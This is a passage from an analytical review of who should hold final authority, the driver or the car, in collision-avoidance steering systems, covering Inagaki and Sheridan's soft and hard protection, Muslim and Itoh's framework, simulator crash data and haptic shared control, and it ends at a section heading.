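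Warnings and automatic braking are equally likely to be triggered falsely, because both depend on the same misreading of a safe situation. A false warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system, while false emergency braking may cause a rear-end collision. Designers can reduce false alarms by letting the computer collect data for longer before it reaches a conclusion. This delay is a bigger problem for warnings than for automatic braking, because it leaves the driver less time to react.

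Lane changes are harder for the computer than braking. A car can reliably detect whether the driver is pressing the brake, but to stop a lane change early it has to infer the driver's intention, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror. Inagaki and Sheridan also distinguish two ways the system can intervene in a lane change. Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still complete the lane change by turning it harder. Under hard protection, the driver's steering has no effect for a short time, and the driver cannot override the system.

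| | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lane change is unsafe and the computer recognises this | Prevents the accident if the driver heeds the warning | Prevents the accident if the driver gives way to the resistance | Prevents the accident |
| The lane change is safe but the computer classifies it as unsafe | The driver is annoyed and can carry on | The driver has to push harder | The driver loses the chance to change lanes |
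| The driver has no plan to change lanes but the computer infers one | The driver hears a pointless warning | The driver probably notices nothing | The driver probably notices nothing |

The last row is a small point in favour of acting, because if the system makes no sound, a driver who is not steering will not notice that the wheel has become stiffer.

Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that letting the machine take authority is "effective and indispensable" for avoiding accidents. Their formulas support "effective" better than "indispensable". The formulas show that automatic action prevents more accidents than a warning once an emergency exists, but they do not weigh this benefit against the harm from false interventions, which depends on how rare emergencies are. If a car passes through 100,000 safe moments for every emergency the driver misses, and mistakes one safe moment in 10,000 for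 an emergency, it will brake unnecessarily ten times for each real emergency. If it makes that mistake once in a million safe moments, it will brake unnecessarily once for every ten emergencies. Most people would want the second car but not the first, yet the formulas rank automatic braking above a warning in both.

The formulas also assume that the driver's behaviour is fixed. Japanese regulators feared that drivers would pay less attention if the car could save them, so emergency braking at the time was meant only to reduce the damage from a collision. Inagaki thought this fear was exaggerated for emergency systems, because a driver who relies on cruise control can relax for minutes, while one who relies on emergency braking gains a few seconds and risks their life. Some drivers in Banks's simulator did wait for the brakes to act, but nobody could get hurt there, so it remains unclear whether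 drivers would do the same on real roads.

In simulator experiments that Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai published in 2007 and 2008, drivers' acceptance depended on which error the car was correcting. They readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, although it prevented more accidents than a warning. The computer never misread anything, so false alarms cannot explain the difference. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do and resist one that forbids what they want to do. They see soft protection as a solution, because the machine intervenes first and the driver can then take the authority back.

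### Sharing control and trading it

Soft protection works because driver and system can act on the steering together. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) quotes the 1978 passage in which Sheridan and Verplank named this arrangement shared control. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. For example, control is shared when the wheel nudges the driver back towards the middle of the lane, and traded when the system steers alone until the driver takes the wheel again.

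The fullest attempt to build a design framework for cars from these ideas is Muslim and Itoh's *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* (2018), from Inagaki's university, Tsukuba. Sharing control keeps the driver involved, which guards against the out-of-the-loop problem and preserves the driver's authority. But trading control is better at preventing errors, because the system can act without the driver's cooperation. Muslim and Itoh therefore want a system that shares control first and trades it only if sharing fails.

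They take three kinds of sharing from Sheridan's work:

- Extension: the system strengthens what the driver is already doing. Power steering is an example, and so is a collision-avoidance system that adds braking force when the driver brakes too gently.
- Relief: driver and system both act on the same control, and may push in opposite directions. A lane-keeping system that turns the wheel against a drift works like this, and the driver can overpower it.
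- Partitioning: each does a different part of the driving. With adaptive cruise control, the system handles speed and the driver steers.

Other researchers define these categories differently. In Inagaki's 2003 chapter, relief means reducing the driver's burden and doesn't imply a conflict. De Winter and colleagues classify cruise control as trading because the system takes over speed control entirely, but it can also reasonably be called sharing if the task is driving as a whole. The choice of task matters for hard protection too. Muslim and Itoh count it as partitioning because the system steers while the driver keeps the pedals, but if the task is steering alone, the driver has lost all of it.

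Muslim and Itoh also distinguish between whether the car can start an action without asking and whether the driver can stop it. The ten-point scale and the SAE levels combine these two questions, so a level number does not show whether the driver can overrule the car. Muslim and Itoh imagine cruise control that switches itself on when the car passes a certain speed behind another vehicle. The driver can cancel it with a touch of the pedal, and so still has final authority. A pre-crash system's automatic braking also starts without asking, but the driver may have no way to cancel it.

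### The authority threshold and the four criteria

The framework centres on the *authority threshold*, the point at which authority passes from driver to system. A design remains human-centred below this threshold, even if the car is doing all the steering, because the driver can take over again. Beyond it, the driver can hardly regain control. A system could stay below the threshold or jump straight across it, but Muslim and Itoh prefer one that first passes through a stage of shared control, so that the driver feels the intervention growing and can respond before losing authority.

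Four criteria are supposed to govern the passage:

- Mutual understanding: the system compares the driver's state and behaviour with the traffic, and the driver can easily perceive what the system is trying to do and what it is capable of.
- Control authority: control and authority pass smoothly between the two, depending on the abilities and limits of each and on the risk.
- Time criticality: the time left before contact determines whether the system should intervene, and by what means.
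- Risk value: before acting, the system takes account of every surrounding hazard, including those the car will meet during and after the manoeuvre.

Their flowchart for ordinary driving turns this into a procedure. For example, a tired driver on a motorway might keep a good distance from the vehicle ahead but start to wander across the lane.

1. The system divides driving into subtasks, steering and pedal control.
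2. It compares the driver's performance on each subtask with what the situation requires, given the traffic, visibility, speed limit and safe distance to other vehicles. Here the pedal control passes and the steering fails.
3. It leaves the driver in charge of whatever passes.
4. For whatever fails, it adds guidance through the controls. The wheel pushes gently towards the middle of the lane, which corrects the car's path and alerts the driver. The force grows if the driver does not cooperate and fades if the driver does. The driver is still in charge of everything.
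5. If guidance does not bring the driver's performance up to the required level, the system takes over the failing subtask. It now steers, and the driver still controls the speed.
6. The system goes on checking its own performance. The driver can take the steering back at any time by turning the wheel, and the system must also give it back when it reaches a limit. In both cases it returns control gradually, at a pace that depends on how ready the driver is.

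The procedure would correct two faults in the systems described earlier. Control shifts gradually between driver and car, so the driver feels some warning through the hands. The system also takes over only the subtask that is going wrong, which leaves the driver something to do.

Returning control gradually takes time, which a lane-centring system may not have if it loses the road markings in a bend. The rule that the driver can take back control by turning the wheel assumes that the system can tell a recovered driver from one who is still steering badly. If the system took over because the driver was swerving, another swerve looks just like a request for control.

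In ordinary driving, the driver can always take control back, so the flowchart never reaches the authority threshold. Muslim and Itoh treat emergencies separately. They describe a system that varies its support with the driver's input and the risk, measured for instance by time to collision, and that may take over part or all of the task. These are the cases where driver and car really disagree and the four criteria must be used to decide who has the final say.

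### A lane change with 5.4 seconds to spare

A driver travelling at 80 km/h starts to move into the next lane, where another car is 30 metres behind and travelling at 100 km/h. The gap is closing at 5.6 metres per second, so the car behind will catch up in 5.4 seconds if neither changes speed.

Mutual understanding requires the system to find out whether the driver has noticed the other car. A camera can detect a glance at the mirror, but it cannot show whether the driver misjudged the other car's speed, which is the more likely mistake when a fast vehicle is some way back. The driver also needs to understand why the wheel has become stiff. Muslim and Itoh give no figure for how certain the system must be about the driver before it acts.

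Under the control authority criterion, the system should first apply resistance that the driver can overpower and take over the steering only if that fails. The criterion does not specify how strong the resistance should be or how long the system should yield to a driver who keeps pushing.

Time criticality is the criterion that most needs a number. Muslim and Itoh call time to contact essential for setting the threshold but give no value. If contact is 5.4 seconds away and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, they can keep 10 metres clear by slowing about 1.3 metres per second every second, which is mild braking. The lane change is then inconsiderate but hardly dangerous, and a car that refused to make it would be overprotective. If contact is 2 seconds away, the gap is 11 metres, and the same driver would have to brake hard, at about 5.5 metres per second every second, just to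 avoid contact. The case for intervening is then much stronger. Both calculations assume that the driver behind is paying attention, which the system cannot verify.

Under the risk value criterion, the system must also account for hazards ahead. Suppose the driver is changing lanes because of a lorry 12 metres in front doing 70 km/h. The car will reach the lorry in 4.3 seconds, before the other car arrives from behind. Blocking the lane change to prevent the later collision would therefore leave the driver at risk of the earlier one. However, the driver can brake for the lorry, and the closing speed in a collision with it would be half that of a collision with the other car. Muslim and Itoh require the system to compare these risks but offer no formula for doing so.

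Muslim did have to choose numerical thresholds to build working systems. In *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, a doctoral thesis published under the fuller name Alzamili (2020), the first simulator systems acted when the driver turned the wheel more than 0.033 radians (about two degrees) towards a vehicle that was no more than 5 metres away or no more than 2 seconds from contact. In the lane change above, the 2-second limit is reached first, 3.4 seconds after the driver starts to steer. By then the car may be well into the other lane.

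A later experiment in the thesis classified hazards by position. A vehicle 9 to 49 metres behind in the next lane counted as a fast-approach hazard, for which an adaptive version of the system sounded a warning and gradually raised the wheel's resistance from 1.5 to 9.6 newton metres. If position alone triggers this response, the wheel begins to stiffen as soon as the driver steers, whereas if the 2-second limit still applies, nothing happens for 3.4 seconds. Both rules are consistent with the framework, but they would feel quite different to a driver.

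The resistance also raises the question of what counts as "soft". Inagaki and Sheridan describe a wheel that becomes slightly stiffer, but 9.6 newton metres is more than six times the normal resistance in that experiment. Overcoming it on an ordinary steering wheel takes a pull of about 50 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Most drivers could do that on purpose, though a frail one might not do so in time. Making the motor stronger can gradually turn soft protection into hard protection, with no other change to the design.

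### Is a car that refuses to steer still human-centred?

Muslim and Itoh write that a design is machine-centred if the person cannot manage or override its action, which would make hard protection machine-centred. Elsewhere, they find hard protection difficult to judge because the driver still controls the speed, so driver and system determine the car's movement together. Alzamili repeats this defence in the thesis.

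The driver's control of the pedals is a weak justification for letting the car override the steering, because the disagreement is about steering. Billings's own exception to human authority is a better one. He allowed for something close to hard protection that lasts a few seconds, in a situation that engineers have defined beforehand and explained to the driver. Billings also ties authority to responsibility, but the people in the approaching car share the danger and have no say in the lane change.

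The best argument against hard protection is that the system may not detect every hazard. Alzamili's first experiment tested this in one scenario. The driver pulled out to pass a slow vehicle, and the system intervened because of a motorbike in the blind spot. The vehicle in front then stopped suddenly, which the driver could see but the system could not detect. Braking alone was almost certain to be too late, so the driver needed to steer, and there were more rear-end collisions under hard protection than under soft protection. Hard protection is therefore defensible only where the sensors can detect every hazard that could give the driver a good reason to steer. This condition is stricter than shortage of time, and the risk value criterion already includes it.

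Responsibility is the other difficulty. Inagaki and Sheridan warn against blaming people for an accident merely because they had full formal authority, if they had too little time to use it. The same reasoning applies when the car cancels a driver's steering. The driver has no authority for those seconds, so by Billings's argument they cannot fairly be held responsible for the outcome, and someone else, presumably the manufacturer, must be. The four criteria do not cover who is responsible in such cases.

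Muslim and Itoh say that their proposals lack experimental validation, and they leave the position of the authority threshold to further research. Designers can use the framework to choose the order of interventions and check that they haven't missed anything on its list, but two competent teams could apply it to the same car and set the threshold seconds apart.

### Would an index of driver involvement supply the missing number?

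In *DEV*, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) propose a system that continuously adjusts how much of the driving the car does according to the driver, the environment and the vehicle. Each has an index from 0 to 1. Driver involvement is the share of the driver's mental, perceptual and physical resources that is available for driving. Environment complexity is the share of those resources that the situation would demand. Vehicle engagement is the share of the driving that the car's automation could do at that moment, and only a Level 5 car can reach 1.

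The framework works with shortfalls. If driver involvement is 0.8, the driver involvement deficit (DID) is 0.2, and if vehicle engagement is 0.4, the vehicle engagement deficit (VED) is 0.6. For a fixed level of complexity, Halin and colleagues define a cumulative deficit:

CD = VED + DID − 1

In this example CD is −0.2. A negative value means the driver and car together have more than enough resources, so the system can choose how to divide the work. At zero they have just enough. A positive value means they have too few, and as CD approaches this range the car should act, for example by making a safety stop. In effect, the formula checks whether the driver's share and the car's share add up to at least 1.

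This improves on Muslim and Itoh in one respect, because an engineer could in principle calculate the boundary it contains. But that boundary separates enough capacity to drive from too little, while the threshold in the lane-change dispute has to depend on whether a particular action is a mistake. The driver may be alert and fully involved, with the car's sensors working perfectly and the cumulative deficit well below zero, and still be about to pull out in front of a faster car.

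Adding the shares is also questionable. If the driver and the car each have half the necessary resources, they have everything they need between them only if their abilities do not overlap. If both can hold the lane but neither has noticed a cyclist, the shares still add up to 1 and the cyclist is in danger. Halin and colleagues acknowledge that the zero line assumes perfect cooperation between driver and car. The formula also leaves out environment complexity, although they expect a complex road to demand more involvement from the driver.

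None of the indices can yet be measured. Halin and colleagues suggest estimating the driver's deficit from a weighted average of drowsiness, distraction, workload and similar states, or by checking whether the driver has looked at enough of the road to meet the demands of the moment. They describe how to calculate environment complexity as an open question that researchers have largely overlooked, and the model that would turn the three indices into a level of risk has not yet been built. They also leave open how to account for the mode of cooperation, meaning whether driver and car are sharing control or trading it. The lane change depends on that choice, but the framework has no index or rule for it.

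## Did designs built on these ideas prevent collisions in experiments?

Those indices remain theoretical, but researchers at the University of Tsukuba have tested the lane-change dispute in driving simulators. In experiments published between 2012 and 2020, they compared cars that warn the driver, cars that resist the lane change and cars that prevent it. The studies are small and no longer new, but they recorded collisions, so they directly test whether drivers are safer when the car has final authority.

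### Warning, resisting and refusing

In *Design and evaluation of steering protection for avoiding collisions* (2013), Itoh and Inagaki compared three systems for drivers who change lanes when another vehicle is in their blind spot. One sounded an alert, one stiffened the wheel (soft protection) and one cancelled the driver's steering (hard protection). Hard protection prevented the most collisions, and soft protection did about as well as the alert.

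This result raises doubts about soft protection, which Inagaki and Sheridan had favoured because the driver can take the authority back. A driver who believes the next lane is empty can override a stiff steering wheel as easily as ignore a beep. However, an earlier Japanese paper, *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012), had found that both soft and hard protection improved safety, though hard protection did more.

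In both papers, drivers accepted hard protection as readily as soft protection. Drivers in the group's 2007 and 2008 experiments had not fully accepted hard protection, so acceptance seems to depend on details of the design or the test. Itoh and Inagaki concluded that a car may, depending on the context, violate the principle that the human has final authority. Here, the car could detect a hazard that the driver could not see, which is the strongest case for letting the car decide.

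### Hazards the car could not detect

Muslim and Itoh next tested hazards that the car could not detect. *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* (Muslim and Itoh, 2019) summarises three experiments with 130 drivers in total, which Alzamili describes in more detail. Drivers in a Honda simulator kept to 80 km/h in the slow lane of a motorway and overtook vehicles doing 70 km/h. During some overtakes, another vehicle was dangerously placed in the next lane. The simulator's screens did not show the blind spot, even to a driver who turned to look, so these drivers needed the system more than drivers on a real road would.

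In 2016, 24 drivers used soft protection and 24 used hard protection. Soft protection sounded an alert and raised the steering wheel's resistance from 1 to 9.6 newton metres. Hard protection disconnected the steering wheel from the tyres. It sounded one tone before it took over, another when the hazard had passed, and a third three seconds later, when the driver could steer again.

Each driver made 24 lane changes, four of them dangerous. In two of these, the system could detect the vehicle in the blind spot. The other two involved hazards beyond its limits. In one, a car came up from behind at 100 km/h. The driver could see it in the mirror but did not know the system could not detect it. In the other, the system reacted to a motorbike in the blind spot, and then the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly.

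| Collisions, 2016 experiment | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard within the system's limits: side collisions | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Hazard within the system's limits: rear-end collisions | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Hazard beyond the system's limits: side collisions | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Hazard beyond the system's limits: rear-end collisions | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| All collisions | 39 of 96 | 43 of 96 |

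The totals are almost equal because they combine two opposite results. Within the system's limits, hard protection had 3 collisions and soft protection had 7. Beyond those limits, hard protection had 40 and soft protection had 32, and the whole difference came from rear-end collisions, which drivers could hardly avoid without steering. Which system looks better overall therefore depends on the mix of hazards, which the researchers chose. At these rates, hard protection would have fewer collisions than soft protection if fewer than about a third of dangerous lane changes involved something the car could not detect. The numbers are too small to make that threshold reliable, but a carmaker would need to know the real proportion before choosing.

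The side collisions beyond the system's limits may have had a different cause. If hard protection kept its drivers away from the motorbike, as it did with every vehicle in the blind spot, then all 20 of its side collisions involved the fast car, and 20 of the 24 drivers hit a car they could have seen in the mirror. Their practice drives had included only hazards the system caught, and Muslim and Itoh note that drivers assumed the systems were completely reliable. Some may have thought the lane was clear because the system did not react.

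The experiment cannot confirm this because it had no group driving unaided. Unaided drivers in a later experiment crashed in half of their encounters with a fast car, although that car was closer when they began to steer. The two experiments used different drivers and may have counted crashes differently, so this is only weak evidence of overtrust.

In line with their experience, drivers accepted hard protection more when the system could detect the hazard, and soft protection more when it could not. They braked sooner with soft protection in both cases. Alzamili suggests they did so because the wheel still steered the car and they got useful information from its stiffness, whereas a disconnected wheel distracted them.

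### Taking over only when the driver cannot see

For the next experiment, which ran from December 2017 to February 2018, Muslim and Itoh removed the main weakness of the earlier systems. The new versions could detect a vehicle anywhere in the dangerous part of the next lane. The researchers also built an adaptive system, which follows their framework in varying its authority with the situation. It used soft protection when the driver could see the other vehicle and hard protection when the driver could not:

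| Where the other vehicle was | What the driver could see | What the adaptive system did |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the car, towards the front | The front of the vehicle, in the corner of the windscreen | Warned, and raised the wheel's resistance to 5 newton metres |
| Beside the car, towards the rear | The rear of the vehicle, in the mirror | Warned, and raised the resistance to 7 newton metres |
| Entirely in the blind spot | Nothing | Took over the steering |
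| 9 to 49 metres behind, doing 100 km/h | The whole vehicle, in the mirrors | Warned, and gradually raised the resistance to 9.6 newton metres |

Forty drivers took part, ten in each of four groups. Every driver met each hazard once, so each group had 40 chances to crash.

| | Unaided | Soft protection | Hard protection | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, out of 40 | 27 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
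| Average time to avoid the other vehicle and return to the lane | 3.15 s | 2.55 s | 1.16 s | 2.07 s |
| Average time from steering to first braking | 1.22 s | 0.88 s | 1.03 s | 0.88 s |

All three systems clearly helped, and hard protection prevented every collision. Its design nearly guarantees this, since a driver whose wheel is disconnected cannot steer into a vehicle that the car has detected. The experiment also left out the scenario in which a vehicle ahead stops suddenly, where ignoring the driver's steering could do harm. The result shows how well hard protection can work when the car's sensors miss nothing.

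The adaptive system's five collisions point to a flaw in its rule. Alzamili reports that collisions with vehicles in the blind spot rose only in the unaided and soft-protection groups, which suggests that most of the adaptive group's collisions happened elsewhere. They most likely involved the fast car. Drivers could see it but tended to misjudge its speed, and every other vehicle they had met in the next lane had been doing about 80 km/h. The adaptive system gave the driver the final say because the car was visible. A rule based on what drivers can judge, rather than what they can see, would have transferred authority to the system in that case too.

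#### Did the adaptive system strike a balance?

Muslim and Itoh claim that the adaptive system could "strike a balance" between safety, driver performance and trust. It was less safe than hard protection, and they concede in the abstract that it did not perform as well as expected. They also say that it did significantly better than soft protection, but the test they report compares all four groups at once. The adaptive group had 5 collisions and the soft protection group had 10. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. For the gap between 5 and hard protection's 0, the figure is about one in eighteen. Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because each driver contributed four of a group's 40 encounters and one careless driver could change the group's collision rate by ten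 percentage points.

The performance gain over hard protection was that drivers braked 0.15 seconds sooner after returning to their lane behind a slower vehicle doing 70 km/h. At a closing speed of 10 km/h, this preserves about 40 centimetres of the gap between the vehicles. Braking sooner would matter more if the vehicle ahead were braking hard, but this experiment did not test that.

The evidence most favourable to the claim is that drivers with the adaptive system reported more trust in it than drivers with hard protection reported in theirs. However, the simulator gave drivers no sign that they had crashed and had them continue to the end of the drive, so the adaptive group rated their system without knowing how often it had failed to prevent a collision. By the usual definition of calibrated trust, the group with hard protection trusted their system too little, since it never failed.

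If drivers dislike hard protection enough to switch it off, an adaptive system that prevents fewer collisions but stays on might save more lives. The experiment did not test this. Researchers would have to let drivers switch the systems off and observe what they do over months. Without that evidence, "balance" describes a preference for a more moderate design, and the stricter design prevented more collisions in the experiment.

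Muslim and Itoh also used steering angle as a measure of understanding, reasoning that drivers who understood an intervention would turn the wheel less against it. In both the 2016 and the 2017–18 experiments, drivers with soft protection turned it least and those with hard protection turned it most. A simpler explanation is that a wheel with 9.6 newton metres of resistance is hard to turn, whatever the driver understands. The correlation between trust and steering angle in the 2016 experiment was also weak, at 0.27, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. As Alzamili points out, what drivers do with the wheel affects safety only when the wheel is steering the car.

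### Four weeks of practice

Drivers in those experiments used the systems for a few hours on a single day. The researchers ran a longer test from July to October 2018. Muslim and Itoh (2020) report it in full in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*. Forty-two drivers came to the simulator once a week for four weeks, driving unaided in the first session and with the adaptive system in the other three. Before the second session they read a two-page manual of about 500 words and practised twice. Before the third they had 30 minutes of training with slides, pictures and sounds. Before the fourth they had 30 minutes of practical training in the simulator, with explanations from the experimenters.

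In each session, every driver met the same four kinds of hazard as in the previous experiment. The table shows crashes out of 42 for each hazard and out of 168 for each session.

| Session | Vehicle beside, towards the front | Vehicle in blind spot | Vehicle beside, towards the rear | Fast car from behind | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no system | 8 | 35 | 13 | 21 | 77 |
| 2: after the manual | 0 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 26 |
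| 3: after training with slides | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 4: after practical training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crashes fell by two-thirds in the second session, when drivers first got the system, and then to zero. The second session is the best guide to what car buyers might achieve, because its drivers had a short manual and a couple of practice drives, and many buyers get less preparation than that. Its 15% crash rate is close to the adaptive group's 12.5% in the previous experiment. The fast car caused 16 of the 26 crashes, although Muslim and Itoh had changed the system so that it also slowed the driver's car to 70 km/h for this hazard. This supports the suspicion that the adaptive system's rule works least well when drivers can see a vehicle but misjudge it.

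It is not clear why crashes continued to fall. All 42 drivers went through the sessions in the same order, and no group kept driving without training. Muslim and Itoh acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the training or the extra exposure made the difference. With more exposure, drivers may have become familiar with the system, or they may have learned that in this simulator a slow vehicle ahead often came with another vehicle hidden alongside. Only familiarity with the system would help on a real road. The cause of the drop after the first session is also unclear, because a group that drove unaided for a second week might have crashed less too.

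The steering data add to the doubt. The system was supposed to step in when a driver turned the wheel more than 0.088 radians, or about five degrees, towards an occupied lane. Yet drivers' largest steering angle averaged only 0.05 radians in the third session and 0.04 in the fourth. Muslim and Itoh do not explain the mismatch. Many drivers may have given up the lane change before the system had reason to act. In that case, the perfect result in the last session would be partly due to drivers having learned to expect a staged hazard.

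In the second session the average was 0.18 radians, against 0.10 without any system. Drivers steered less smoothly, and perhaps resisted the wheel more, when they first used the system, even though they crashed much less. Muslim and Itoh attribute this to a poor mental model, which fits the drivers' low ratings of how well they understood the system. Average braking reaction time also fell steadily over the month, from 1.63 seconds to 0.67, but Muslim and Itoh warn that drivers had learned that they would need to brake after an abandoned overtake.

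The crash counts are also approximate. The simulator could not reliably register contact, so the researchers counted a crash whenever the time to collision fell below one second, and a near-crash when it was between one and two. Some "crashes" may therefore have been very close passes. The last session still had 21 near-crashes, and 18 of them involved the blind spot, where the car did the steering. Muslim and Itoh explain that drivers still controlled the speed and could put themselves at risk with the brake or accelerator. If so, partitioning the task, which they had offered as a reason to regard hard protection as human-centred, also lets drivers undermine that protection.

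Trust rose between the second and third sessions and then fell slightly. The three accounts of the experiment disagree about whether that fall was significant. The 2019 paper reports no significant difference, the 2020 article reports p = 0.0501, and the thesis reports p < 0.01. The researchers interpret the final ratings as more appropriate trust because drivers had come to agree with one another. But agreement among drivers does not show that their trust was appropriate, and trust fell in the session when the system's record was best.

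Muslim and Itoh conclude that drivers need training as well as good design. The experiment partly supports this, since one explanation for the later gains is that drivers learned what the system does. But they admit that it is unclear how anyone could give real drivers such intensive training. A car that takes an hour of training to use safely is poorly suited to people who may borrow or rent it.

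### Drivers who hold the wheel

More recent trials have tested other designs, mostly against hazards ahead of the car, and none repeats the Tsukuba comparison. Hiraoka and Motomura (2019) combined steering forces that guide the driver around an obstacle with automatic collision avoidance. They reported that the combination was effective in a simulator, which mildly supports the idea of sharing control first and trading it later.

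Suzuki, Wakasugi and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of the Effectiveness of Collision evasive lateral manoeuvre systems*, examined cars that steer around a hazard. Drivers in their simulator avoided more collisions with such a system than without one, but it could fail whether the car or the driver had the authority to start the manoeuvre. When the car started it, some drivers held the wheel still, and the car could not get round the hazard. When the car waited for the driver to start steering and then helped, some drivers started too late or not at all.

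A driver who holds the wheel may be gripping it in surprise rather than deliberately overriding the car, and the system cannot easily distinguish the two. A stronger motor could overpower a startled driver, but it could also overpower one who had seen a cyclist that the car had missed. Disconnecting the wheel has the same drawback.

In Level 3 cars, the driver may not be watching the road when an emergency begins. A Japanese study of these cars, *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles (Second Report)* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, 2023), found that many drivers intervened while the car was steering around a hazard. Those who intervened when the sideways control force was especially high tended to increase the risk.

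Driver intervention can also reduce the risk of collision. In *Driver Interventions during Emergency Manoeuvres by Level-3 Automated Vehicles* (Homma, Kuriyama and Kodaka, 2022), the car abandoned its emergency manoeuvre when the driver intervened. This lowered the risk of collision when the next lane was empty and raised it when there was a vehicle there. Homma and colleagues suggest that the car should block the driver's input in some situations, such as when the driver steers towards an adjacent vehicle. Itoh and Inagaki's result points to the same rule, and in both cases the rule depends on the car knowing what is in the next lane.

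Drivers seem to judge a refusal in much the same way. Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka (2024), in *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre*, put 42 employees of a car research institute in a simulated Level 3 car. The vehicle in front stopped dead, and the car braked hard but could not avoid hitting it at 23 km/h. Eighteen people tried to steer away, and the car cancelled their steering. Eight of them had a vehicle alongside, so the refusal was sensible, and four were satisfied with it. For the other ten, the next lane was empty and steering would have prevented the crash. Seven of those ten were dissatisfied and one was satisfied, but six of the ten still said they could accept a car that cancels the driver's steering for a good reason.

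## Does it help to keep the driver's hands in the steering?

The cars in those experiments intervened only when a collision threatened, by resisting or blocking the driver's input. Other engineers want the driver and the system to steer together all the time. They expect a driver who feels every correction through the wheel to stay involved, notice mistakes sooner and avoid an abrupt change of control when something goes wrong.

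### The horse and the rider

The best-known model for keeping the driver's hands in the steering comes from NASA's Langley Research Center. In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) ask the reader to imagine cycling through a crowded park while late for an appointment. The cyclist has to stop to read the map, because a bicycle hits whatever is in front of it. A policeman on horseback can look around as he rides, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and he can feel what it is doing through the seat and the reins. If the horse is unsure of the way, it may slow down and draw his attention back.

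The rider can also vary how much to leave to the horse, controlling its movements closely on a tight rein and letting it pick its own path for a while on a loose one. In a car, the driver would take a firmer grip to steer more directly and relax it to let the system do more. No button or chime marks the change, so mode confusion is less likely.

The horse-and-rider model has a weakness when applied to cars now on sale. A rider can read a map because the horse will not walk into a tree, but a Level 2 car may drive into something it has failed to detect, so its driver must keep watching. Flemisch and colleagues also warn that riders must stay vigilant even on routine rides, that riding takes substantial training, and that it would be premature to expect engineers to build anything as intelligent as a horse. A later paper, *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles*,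 applies the idea to cars and presents prototypes and pilot data.

### Guidance that works like a spring

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, turned the general idea into guidelines that an engineer can check. Drawing partly on Billings, they argue that the human operator should:

- always remain in control, while being able to feel or start smooth shifts of authority;
- receive continuous feedback about what the automation does and where its limits are;
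- interact with the automation continuously;
- perform better, work less hard, or both.

They believe that haptic guidance can meet all four. The driver and the system both push on the same steering wheel, and the position of the wheel still determines where the car goes. The driver can therefore feel both what the car is doing and how far the system's intended steering differs from their own. The driver remains in control only if the motor is weaker than the driver's arms.

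Most designs behave as if a spring joined the steering wheel to the angle that the system has calculated as best:

guidance torque = K × (target angle − actual angle)

K is the stiffness of the spring. Real systems usually add a damping term, which depends on how fast the gap is changing. If K is 0.5 newton metres per degree and the driver holds the wheel straight when the target is 10 degrees to the left, the driver feels a torque of 5 newton metres to the left. On an ordinary steering wheel that is about 26 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a 2.5-kilogram bag.

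The driver's arms also act like a spring around the angle that the driver intends, and the grip sets how stiff that spring is. Ignoring friction and the pull of the tyres, the wheel settles at the average of the two intended angles, weighted by stiffness. The table uses invented but plausible figures for a driver who intends to go straight, with a stiffness of 0.1 for a relaxed grip and 0.5 for a firm one:

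| System's stiffness (newton metres per degree) | Torque needed to hold the wheel straight | Wheel angle, relaxed grip | Wheel angle, firm grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 newton metre | 5° left | 1.7° left |
| 0.5 | 5 newton metres | 8.3° left | 5° left |
| 2 | 20 newton metres | 9.5° left | 8° left |

Control ranges from the driver steering alone at very low stiffness to the system steering alone at very high stiffness. The designer can choose any division of authority in between and change it while the car is moving. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), a framework for teaching advanced driving skills, uses this range to reduce assistance as the learner progresses. At assistance level 100, the system can complete the track if the learner barely disturbs the wheel, and later the learner takes over the steering completely.

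### Why drivers fight the wheel

If the road bends to the left and the driver has not noticed, the system in the middle row of the table works well, because it steers most of the way round the bend for a relaxed driver. But if the road is straight and the camera has picked up an old lane marking in roadworks, the same spring pulls the car out of its lane. To go straight, the driver with a firm grip has to steer as if aiming 10 degrees to the right, and keep up a torque of 5 newton metres for as long as the target is wrong.

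No fixed stiffness of steering guidance suits both following a lane and avoiding obstacles. Abbink and colleagues describe experiments, published by Griffiths and Gillespie in 2005, in which guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and cut the demand on drivers' vision by about 29%. But when the researchers put obstacles in the middle of the lane, which was still the guidance's target, drivers with guidance steered with more effort and hit more obstacles than drivers without it.

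Abbink's group at Delft raised the stiffness as the car approached the edge of the lane. Drivers kept to the lane better and moved the wheel less, but some still fought the guidance because its path differed from theirs. The group also tried changing the target. In one design, the system switched its target to a new lane when the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, and using the turn signal reduced the force needed. In another, the wheel became easier to turn away from an obstacle straight ahead, so the driver chose which side to pass on and the guidance then helped. In a simulator, drivers crashed less often with this second design than unaided and responded at least a tenth of a second sooner. A car at 100 km/h travels nearly three metres in that time.

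### A controller that adopts the driver's path

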